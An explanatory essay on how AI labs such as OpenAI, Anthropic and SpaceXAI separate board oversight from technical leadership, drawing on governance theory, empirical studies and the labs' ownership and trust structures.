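# Separating board oversight from technical leadership at AI labs

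## What boards, executives and technical leaders each do at an AI lab

An AI lab is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A board of directors has legal control of the company, and a chief executive runs it day to day. The lab's technical leaders are the executives and senior researchers who decide what to train, how to test it and what to propose for release. Separating board oversight from technical leadership means having different people make and supervise those decisions.

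Any large company has to decide how far to separate board oversight from technical leadership. AI labs say they have an unusual reason to care. Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, warned investors before its stock-market listing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", as NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body with a public mission the power to choose most or all of the company's directors.

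### What a board decides, and what it leaves alone

A board's main power is to appoint and remove the chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law-review article on AI start-ups, describes the board's other work at a typical venture-backed company. Directors approve pay, stock options and the budget, advise on decisions with long-term consequences, such as whether to sell the company, and otherwise supervise. Most outside directors have other careers. They meet a few times a year, read what management sends them and ask questions about it.

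Suppose a lab has just finished training a new model. Its researchers find that the model can help an attacker break into computer systems, and that the safeguards against this fail more often than hoped. The lab could launch now and watch for abuse, or spend two more months improving the safeguards. The chief executive decides after the head of research reports the results and the sales team warns that a rival will launch within weeks.

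The directors of an ordinary technology company would probably never vote on this decision, and they might not know about it during the few days it was open. They would have influenced it earlier by picking the chief executive, approving the money for the computers and perhaps adopting a written policy on the tests a model must pass. They could also judge it afterwards by asking whether management followed the policy and replacing someone if it had not.

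Some labs have tried to close that gap. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors of the charity that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, which, according to The Conversation, might include halting a release. Each lab can choose whether its board should hold such a power, because company law gives the board authority over the whole business and lets it delegate as much or as little as it likes.

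### Three kinds of separation

People who want a lab's board to be "independent" of management may mean any of three arrangements, and a company can adopt one without the others.

The most modest way to separate oversight from leadership is to give the posts of chair and chief executive to different people. The chair runs the board's meetings and usually sets the agenda, so a chief executive who is also chair has a large say in what the board discusses. Elon Musk holds both posts at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. He combined SpaceX with his AI company xAI in 2026, as Reuters reported in *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, lists him as chief technical officer as well as chief executive and chairman,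 so he leads the engineers, the management and the board that supervises both.

Anthropic separates the posts of chair and chief executive, but only slightly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, as both president and chair. As president, she is part of the management that the board supervises. Companies whose chair is an insider often name a lead independent director to represent the outside directors. Anthropic's is Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At OpenAI, Bret Taylor is chair and Sam Altman is chief executive.

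Boards can also separate oversight from management by filling the other seats with independent directors, who are not employees and have no material financial tie to the company or its management. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. According to Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*, an exempt company does not need an independent majority or independent committees on pay and nominations. Only the audit committee must still consist entirely of independent directors.

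SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic all qualify for the exemption. SpaceX told investors that it intended to rely on it, while Meta has kept a mostly independent board anyway. Anthropic has used it to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations. Boards with an insider majority are rare. Dastin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors that found them at only 3 to 4 per cent of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. OpenAI is outside these rules for now because it has no listed shares. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without fixing a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

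The third arrangement puts a separate legal body above the operating company. At OpenAI that body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group, and appoints all of its directors. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and elect four of the seven directors. Neither body runs the business. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, Anthropic's trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. A trustee who disliked the release in the example above would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to act on management. This process could easily take longer than the release decision.

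A separate legal body does not guarantee different directors, either. In February 2026 all but one of the directors concerned sat on both of OpenAI's boards, and The Conversation asked how they could oversee themselves. Taylor chairs both. One exception is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sits on the Foundation's board but attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer, as the OpenAI Foundation explained when it appointed him.

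### Whom directors have to serve

Directors cannot pursue whatever aims they please. The law tells them whose interests to serve, and the answer depends on the kind of organisation.

In an ordinary company, directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A sale is an extreme case. In everyday business, American courts give directors a great deal of room, and an ordinary board could hold back a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company. It would find it harder to defend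 a delay that protected outsiders but left shareholders permanently worse off.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic describes this duty as balancing its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. If Twitter had been a PBC when it was sold, its board could have considered who the buyer was as well as the price.

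The law does not fix how much weight each interest gets, so the board decides. The board also decides what to report about the good and harm the company does. The PBC form therefore helps directors who already want to hold a model back, but puts little pressure on those who do not. There is little experience to draw on. The PBCs that listed before Anthropic, including the spectacles company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller.

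A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its mission and may not take a share of its earnings, and state attorneys general oversee them in place of owners. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's plans before it adopted its present structure in October 2025. Because the directors' duty is to the mission, its wording matters a great deal. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely". A scholar of non-profit accountability, writing in The Conversation, thinks the change will make it hard to hold either board to account for safety. That may be a little too pessimistic, since the 2025 agreement requires the Group's directors to set financial considerations aside when they decide questions of safety and security, which is stricter than the usual PBC duty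 to balance interests.

Anthropic's trust is another variation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust". Its trustees work towards a stated aim, whereas trustees ordinarily look after property for particular people.

A lab might want supervisors like these because investors in a typical start-up take board seats to protect their money, so the people watching management stand to gain from a launch. The sums at labs are very large. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months. Its staff also have a stake, and NPR estimates their combined shares at $232 billion. Nearly everyone inside the company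 therefore loses something when a model is late.

Anthropic set up its trust with this kind of problem in mind. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the decision whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of what a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh against profit. Anthropic worried that this legal form allows directors to weigh such decisions but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders for how they do it. A mere promise would be weaker still. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the motto had no legal force.

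However, if investors don't supervise the directors, the people who do may not be accountable to anyone in particular. Investors can use the share price to judge whether directors are doing their job. Nobody has a comparable measure for the benefit of humanity, and the experts in La Nación's report think Anthropic has wide leeway to choose its own.

### Hearing more or objecting more

In all of these arrangements, a board that is closer to management hears more but objects less readily.

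Two directors might review the release described earlier. One is a co-founder who works at the lab. She has read the test results and knows which engineers are uneasy, but she also helped set the launch date and holds shares that will rise if the launch goes well. The other is a retired official with no shares and no friends in the company, so he would lose nothing by saying no. But he knows about the tests only from the launch team's summary, which may leave out the one result that would have changed his mind.

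Both failures have occurred, one at Tesla and the other at OpenAI. Tesla lists most of its directors as independent, yet its board includes Musk's brother and a former chief technology officer of the company. In 2024 a judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package because the board that awarded it had lacked independence. At OpenAI, the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023 complained that he had made it harder for them to do their job by not being "consistently candid" with them.

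Both examples need qualifying. A later ruling restored Musk's pay. Half of OpenAI's six directors in 2023 worked at the company, including Altman, so having insiders on the board did not keep the other directors informed. A board that is close to management tends to know more about the company, but it can also get that knowledge without being close, for instance from its own staff or directly from outside testers.

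### The five labs compared

Ownership is a poor guide to control at most of these companies. The OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group in February 2026, but it appoints all the Group's directors, which an ordinary investor with the same stake could not do. The size of the stake therefore doesn't support The Conversation's conclusion that the Foundation had given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

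Anthropic is the hardest to classify. The trust chooses a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders.

The other three labs have no comparable body. Musk controls about 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes through a special class of shares.

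| Lab (December 2026) | Legal form | Who holds ultimate control | Separate mission body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted PBC under a charity | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the company's directors | Yes, the Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed in November 2026 | Shared between the trust (four of seven directors) and the co-founders (50.1% of most other votes) | Yes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
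| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's co-founders, through special shares | None known |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, through a majority of votes | None known |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 85% of votes | None known |

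## Deciding whether to separate oversight from management, and how far

Economists have a standard explanation for why large organisations separate the people who propose decisions from the people who approve them. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why so many organisations survive even though the people running them own little of what is at stake. The managers of a large company mostly spend shareholders' money, and the president of a university spends donors' money. Such companies and universities are common, even though one might expect the people running them to waste the money or steer it towards themselves.

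### The case for separation

Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results, which includes rewarding or punishing the people responsible. They call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and the same people usually do both because they know the work. Approving and checking are "decision control". Their central claim is that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, an organisation survives by separating management from control. One person can propose some decisions and approve others, as long as nobody has sole charge of both management and control for the same decision.

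At the lab whose new model can help an attacker break into computer systems, the research and product teams propose the launch and would carry it out. Under Fama and Jensen's rule, someone else has to approve it, and someone should later check how much abuse followed and whether the tests had predicted it. If the chief executive approves it, the research team has a supervisor, but nobody supervises the chief executive, who set the launch date and is responsible for sales. The usual remedy is a board, which Fama and Jensen found at the top of nearly every organisation of this kind. The only donor-funded exception they knew of was the Roman Catholic Church.

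Fama and Jensen did not think every organisation needs to separate oversight from management. In a small, simple business, one or two people hold the detailed knowledge that matters, and explaining it to an overseer would take more effort than it was worth. Such businesses let the same people propose and approve decisions, and they limit the damage by keeping ownership among those people, as family firms and partnerships do. In what Fama and Jensen call a complex organisation, the knowledge is spread across many people. Size is a poor guide to complexity, since a small research university can still be complex.

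A large AI lab is complex in Fama and Jensen's sense, because the engineer who saw a safeguard fail is rarely the person who knows what a delay would cost. A new lab with five founders may not be, but Fama and Jensen also expected small firms to separate oversight from management once outsiders invested venture capital, and training large models takes a great deal of outside money.

Their theory gives only limited support to a board made up of outsiders. They expected a listed company's board to include several top managers, usually as its most influential members, because each could tell the board about the others' proposals and performance. For this to work, these managers need protection from reprisals, so the chief executive should not be able to fire them without the board's consent. Outside directors settle disputes among the managers and handle matters where managers have obvious conflicts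 of interest, such as their own pay.

Fama and Jensen argue that listed companies can tolerate many insiders on their boards because shareholders can rely on a takeover as a last resort. If the board and the managers protect each other, somebody can buy the company and replace them all. Nobody can take over a charity this way, so charities give few or no insiders a vote on the board.

Nobody can buy control of any of the five large AI labs without the consent of a founder, a trust or a charity. In this respect, even the listed labs are more like the charities Fama and Jensen describe than the companies. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, most insiders should therefore stay off a lab's board, but that would deprive the board of its best-informed members. Universities have long had the same difficulty because their trustees are mainly donors who know little about research. They rely on reports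 from faculty committees and on outside reviewers, under more formal rules than companies normally use.

### Why labs may need separation more than other companies

Fama and Jensen's evidence is that organisations that separate oversight from management survive competition, which they take as a sign that such organisations deliver what customers want at the lowest price. This supports separation as a way to protect investors and donors, but it has no bearing on people who never dealt with the organisation. The case for separation at AI labs mostly concerns such people, so it needs further argument.

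Fama and Jensen argue for separating oversight from management when the people making decisions don't bear most of the consequences. For harm to outsiders, that condition holds at any lab, however its shares are divided, even one whose founder runs it and owns most of it. Fama and Jensen would worry about such a founder less than about a hired manager, since he loses his own money when he decides badly. But if a criminal uses the lab's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The founder suffers only if the harm comes back to the company through lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. Competition will not push labs to separate the two roles, though, because investors may pay more for shares in a company that protects them but have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

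Commercial pressure matters more because safety tests don't give clear answers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman from OpenAI in 2023, told NPR in September 2026 that "there isn't any settled science for how to develop AI safely". She explained in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that labs have some evidence that a new system is fine and some that it is not, and that each lab weighs the two a little differently. People who gain from a launch can honestly read mixed evidence as favouring it. An overseer who gains nothing from the launch is most useful when the evidence is mixed, because a clear failure would probably worry the chief executive too.

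Toner also described the labs as "locked in a race" and doubted whether the public could trust them with "a competitor breathing down their neck". Companies can resist this pressure, as OpenAI had just shown by delaying its latest model over safety concerns. Separating oversight from management only partly protects against it. Directors who own no shares do not lose money when a rival launches first, but they may still believe the rival is more careless and that losing ground to it would be bad for the world. A director with a public mission could find that argument more persuasive than an investor would. No board can settle the argument alone, because it depends on what the other labs do.

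Labs also rely heavily on the character of whoever runs them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now leads a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. In June 2026 remarks in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI governance*, she said that the integrity of a lab's people matters "a lot", because they make many small decisions every day, but that "institutional design" gets less attention. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that she was worried less about any particular leader than about too few people making consequential decisions. Similarly, Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Dario Amodei thinks a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

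Neither of them was arguing specifically for a stronger board, and a board still relies on character, since its members can also be vain, timid or wrong. But with a board, a bad decision requires two failures, one by the chief executive and one by the directors. This protection is worth little unless the directors can reach a different conclusion from the chief executive, which is hard if he chose them or supplies all their information.

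### What separation costs

Toner's own experience illustrates the main objection. She has said that OpenAI's board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*) and has accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. But the directors would have been in a weak position even with a perfectly honest chief executive, because someone still had to decide which of thousands of test results, complaints and plans were worth their time.

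A board can try to avoid this by relying on specialist staff for the information it needs to check the chief executive, but that may not help if the chief executive controls the staff. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this flaw in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The board learned about dangerous capabilities from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal staff group that reviews the evidence and advises management. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the rules did not protect them from removal.

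Outside directors who sit on several boards may also lack the time to oversee a company well. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004), a study of American industrial firms, found that companies were less profitable and had a lower market value relative to their accounting value when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. The link between poor results and the chief executive's departure was also weaker at these companies, and in that respect independent but busy boards looked the same as boards dominated by insiders. These are correlations, and companies with weak governance might be more willing to tolerate busy directors. Still, holding the chief executive accountable for results is close to what a lab wants from its overseers, and the finding suggests that independent directors add little if they lack the time to do it.

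The industrial firms in that study probably changed more slowly than an AI lab does, so a lack of time should do more harm at a lab. Staff may also reject the judgment of people they consider unqualified. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter telling the directors who had removed Altman that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as Fan and Nguyen recount. The employees wanted Altman back, so the letter is poor evidence of how competent the directors were, but it does show that a board can fail to convince staff of its competence when it most needs their support.

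Divided authority also slows decisions. Caputo, who favours independent safety teams, concedes that they would create friction and use resources that could otherwise go into useful products. Delay is more serious when safety depends on acting quickly. If a model already in use starts helping people break into banks, management should not have to wait for a committee to meet before switching it off. This is an argument against requiring two approvals for every decision, but a lab can let management stop anything on its own and require the board's agreement only to go ahead with a launch.

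The last drawback is that customers, journalists and legislators may worry less than they should if a lab has an impressive committee that cannot do much. Caputo writes that OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation, or for waiting for Congress, and that California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024 partly on the basis of such claims. If the labs' internal checks were weak, the public lost some protection and got very little in return.

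A review of a company can reassure outsiders in the same way. After Altman's return, OpenAI relied on a law firm's conclusion that there had been no need to fire him. According to The Decoder, former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shared the report inside or outside the company. Without it, nobody else could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. Toner has a similar worry about outside auditors. Several labs have promised to admit them voluntarily, and she thinks this leaves the auditors "a little bit at the mercy of the company".

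### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

More time, better staff and more openness could in principle fix all of these problems. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) identifies another that is harder to fix, because the board's strictness causes it. In the paper's model, a board advises the chief executive but also monitors him and can overrule him. He welcomes the advice but not the monitoring, and the same information makes the board better at both.

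1. The chief executive knows something about a project that the board does not, and he chooses whether to share it.
2. If he shares it, the board gives him better advice, and the project is more likely to succeed.
3. However, a board that knows more also monitors him more closely, so he is more likely to lose control of the decision.
4. An independent board is a tougher monitor than a friendly one, so he risks more by telling it the same thing.
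5. If the board is tough enough, the risk outweighs the value of the advice, and he keeps the information to himself.

In an invented example, a chief executive values good advice at 10 and control of the decision at 40. If telling a friendly board about a problem raises his chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, his expected loss is 4, so he tells it. If telling a strict board raises the chance by 50 points, his expected loss is 20, so he says nothing. Once the increase passes 25 points, the expected loss exceeds the value of the advice and he stops telling the board. A board stricter than that learns less from him, and shareholders may do better with a friendlier one that hears about the problem.

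Adams and Ferreira wrote about companies in general, and their model fits AI labs unevenly. A lab's chief executive has good reason to want the board's advice on raising money or dealing with governments, but less reason to want a non-technical director's opinion on why a safeguard fails. Even a friendly board might therefore hear little about technical safety, because its advice on the subject would be of little use to him. Choosing directors who understand the technology would give him more reason to talk to them, as well as improving the board's judgment.

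The model also depends on the chief executive deciding what the board learns. If test results go to the directors automatically, or if they can question the researchers themselves, a board loses much less by being strict. For a lab, giving directors this independent access to information seems better than making the board friendly. A friendly board can be best for shareholders because they gain from good advice, but people outside the company gain much more from the board's refusal when an AI model is dangerous.

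A lab could also have one body advise the chief executive and another supervise him, an arrangement Adams and Ferreira compare with having a single board. The chief executive could then seek advice without immediately giving his supervisors information they could use against him, although they would need some other way to find out what he had said. OpenAI's two boards provide little of this separation, because their membership overlaps so much that a chief executive who confides in one has in effect told the other.

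### What studies of ordinary companies found

Testing whether independent directors help is difficult because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may appoint outsiders to calm its investors, and a simple comparison would then make the outsiders look responsible for the trouble. For years researchers found no convincing evidence that outside directors improved performance.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided this problem by studying a change in the rules. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new American rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. Because the affected companies had not chosen the change, what happened to them afterwards is better evidence of the outside directors' effect.

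Adding outside directors improved a company's performance where they could easily learn about the business, and worsened it where learning was difficult. An average across all companies would have hidden this, because the gains and losses partly cancel out. Duchin and colleagues suggest that the losses may occur because poorly informed directors push a company into unprofitable choices. On this account, uninformed outsiders can do harm by voting on decisions they do not understand and by taking seats that better-informed people could have had.

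Other evidence on such reforms is no more encouraging. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* calls the academic evidence that mandatory changes made boards more effective "inconclusive", and suggests that committee work may be one reason. Stock-exchange rules require certain committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Managers are not in the room, so even if a reform makes directors more willing to challenge them, the more time directors spend in these committees, the fewer chances they have to do so.

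Carrying the size of any of these effects over to AI labs would be a mistake. The studies measure how well companies did for their shareholders, and a lab could do well for them while exposing everyone else to serious risk. A board that held back a profitable but dangerous model would count as a failure by this measure. Rare disasters also barely show up in company accounts, and there are too few large labs to repeat Duchin and colleagues' comparison on them.

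The mechanism that Duchin and colleagues found is more likely to apply to AI labs than their numbers are. Outsiders must understand a business before they can improve its decisions, whether the aim is profit or safety. Learning about a lab is probably hard for outsiders, since many of the important facts concern unreleased models and the experts disagree about how to interpret those facts. Judging by the study's evidence, simply adding outsiders to a lab's board could easily make its decisions worse. But a lab can make learning easier by giving directors regular reports, access to staff and expert help, and then the same outsiders may improve its decisions.

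### See, act and hold

These arguments can be put into a simple calculation. To stop an unsafe release, a board has to see the problem, act on it and make its decision hold. The chance of stopping the release is therefore

chance the board sees the problem × chance it acts × chance the decision holds,

where the second chance assumes that the board has seen the problem, and the third that it has acted. The figures below are purely illustrative arithmetic, and nobody has measured them at any lab.

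| Board | Sees | Acts | Holds | Unsafe releases stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to management | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Distant | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Distant, with its own information | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| The same, but unable to make decisions hold | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The close board learns about almost every unsafe release but allows most of them. The distant board is far more willing to refuse, but it stops fewer because it learns about only three in ten. It would need to learn about four in ten to match the close board. With its own sources of information, it stops twice as many as the close board. That advantage disappears if management, investors or staff can usually reverse its decisions. OpenAI's directors had a decision reversed in 2023, when Altman returned within days of being fired. A distant board with good information needs its decisions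 to hold a little under half the time to match the close board.

A lab could also improve oversight without making the board more distant. If the close board acted on eight in ten of the problems it saw, it would stop 6.5 unsafe releases too. To get there, a lab could protect the insiders on its board from dismissal, as Fama and Jensen suggested, or cut the link between their pay and the launch. This may be harder than it sounds, because friendships and shares in the company take longer to go away than the afternoon a director might need to learn about a test result.

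The calculation assumes a lab can set each of the three chances separately. Adams and Ferreira argue that it cannot, because a board that becomes more willing to act may get less information. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. A chief executive who expects a refusal may fix the safeguards before asking, so a board that rarely refuses anything may be doing its job very well or very badly.

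A board will also block some safe releases. Suppose a lab proposes 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe, and the close board wrongly blocks 2 of the 90 safe ones while the distant, well-informed board wrongly blocks 9. The distant board then stops about three more unsafe releases but also blocks seven more safe ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe release does a little more than twice as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one release in 100 is unsafe and the boards' error rates stay the same, an unsafe release would have to do about 24 times as much harm.

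Even 24 times may be a low estimate for a model that can help people attack power stations, but it is probably far too high for a small update to a writing tool, where the board would mostly be keeping a useful product from people who want it. A distant board without good information has no such defence. If it refuses launches out of general suspicion, it may block more safe releases than the close board and still catch fewer unsafe ones.

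### How far to go

A lab does not need the same degree of separation for every decision. Separation makes the most sense where a mistake could badly hurt people outside the company and would be difficult to undo, and the least sense for routine product changes. Which decisions need the most separation should depend on what a model can do. A chief executive who judges this case by case can avoid the board by calling a launch routine, so someone else should set the criteria in advance.

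Fama and Jensen's four steps also give a reason to separate the posts of chair and chief executive, even at a lab that wants to go no further. A chief executive who is also chair proposes decisions and then leads the body that approves them. Separating the posts has little downside, because the board loses no information. But it achieves little if the new chair is close to the chief executive.

Separation can also extend below the board. Caputo argues that independent safety oversight has proved ineffective when it exists only at board level, and that labs also need safety teams whose members the chief executive cannot easily remove. Fama and Jensen similarly expected complex organisations to separate oversight from management at every level, because the people at the top cannot know enough to check everything. At a lab, this could mean that the team testing a model does not report to the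 person who promised customers a launch date.

The hardest case is a lab that wants an independent board but will not let the directors find things out for themselves. Such a board provides only detached oversight, meaning it has formal power without the information, knowledge, staff or support to use it. It does worse than a board full of insiders in the illustrative figures, yet it may reassure the public more. Such a lab would do better to keep some well-informed insiders on the board, protect them from dismissal by the chief executive, and avoid calling the board independent.

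## Deciding who appoints the overseers

Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive will find it hard to refuse that person, even if they look independent on paper. Anyone judging a lab's board should therefore find out who can appoint directors, who can remove them, and who can change the rules for doing either. The power to change the rules is easy to overlook because companies often set it out in unpublished agreements.

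In an ordinary start-up, investors hold most of the power to appoint the board. Fan and Nguyen point out that if the company later runs short of money, new investors may demand to choose the board before they invest. AI labs need far more money than most start-ups, so a lab that gives this power to someone else should expect investors to ask for it eventually.

### OpenAI's directors choose their own successors

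The directors of the OpenAI Foundation fill vacancies on their own board, and they can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group. Because the Foundation is a charity, nobody else votes on who sits on its board. State attorneys general can go to court over serious misconduct, but they cannot replace a director for being too trusting.

Letting the board appoint its own members keeps investors from choosing the directors. But directors usually pick people they know and respect, so the board will probably stay as sceptical or as compliant as it already is. There is no annual election in which outsiders could correct a mistake.

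OpenAI's directors have not always chosen new directors freely, though. Fan and Nguyen recount that when the board removed Altman in November 2023, a protest letter from employees demanded two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Within two days OpenAI had announced a new board with Taylor as its chair. The old directors still had the formal right to choose, but nearly all the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft. Taylor may have been acceptable to everyone anyway, and Hurd did not get a seat.

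OpenAI's rules are harder to change than those of the other labs, because some of them are part of its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI struggled to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, whereas none of the other four labs appears to need a public official's consent to weaken its oversight.

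### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from Class T shares, which Anthropic created at the close of a 2023 funding round and issued only to the trust. The shares carry no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder business, but they let the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. The trust held 1,000 of them until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

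Anthropic increased the number of directors the trust could elect in steps, as time passed and the company raised money, and committed to a trust-elected majority within four years. On 14 April 2026, ahead of that deadline, it announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has reviewed the trust's actual influence, was less sure, and answered "Kinda" to his own question about whether the trust really elected a majority.

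Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the trust, like the OpenAI Foundation's board, tends to stay as it is. They may have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it said the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company a voice in who supervises it, though not a veto. The trust also seems to be party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thinks could limit whom it puts on the board.

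Anthropic intends the trust to have five members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair, and Ben Bernanke, who used to lead the Federal Reserve, joined more recently. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, also became a trustee but was missing from a later list of only three trustees. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees, which suggests that the labs consider few people for these posts.

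The public could not sue trustees who neglected their job, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to bring the case. According to the account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's terms can instead be enforced by the company or by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but both might be content with trustees who did very little.

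### What the stock-market listing changed

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, three groups elected its seven directors. The trust elected four, the ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi.

Razavi's seat used to carry more power than a single vote. As loops points out, an earlier version of the company's charter required certain decisions to have approval from either the investors' director or 61 per cent of the board. On a board of seven, 61 per cent means five people, so the trust's four directors could not have made those decisions alone. Outsiders did not know which decisions the rule covered, because the list was in a secret agreement. The charter of September 2026 no longer contained the rule, though a private agreement with investors may still give their director some powers.

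The listing created a new structure with five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect |
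| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |

The single Class F share gives the founders control over the three seats the trust does not fill. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of the seven can control the result, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors this voting power does not depend on how many shares the founders own and that issuing more shares will not dilute it.

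The founders still have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares for each of them, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, that is about $20 billion each, and together they own roughly an eighth of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity. This weakens the financial incentive but leaves each of them with about $4 billion that depends on the share price.

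Large business partners have less formal influence. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. They probably hold these as Class N shares, which do not let them vote for directors. They can still put pressure on Anthropic because they supply its computing power. Class N shares generally turn into voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so outside investors will gain more of the ordinary votes over time, but the founders' 50.1 per cent will not shrink.

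Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, argues that the structure also borrows from the New York Times. The newspaper's controlling family holds a special class of shares that elects about 70 per cent of the directors, while public shareholders elect the rest. The trust's shares at Anthropic work in much the same way. But the family owns a valuable stake that it can pass on to its children, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake and must be re-elected by one another every year.

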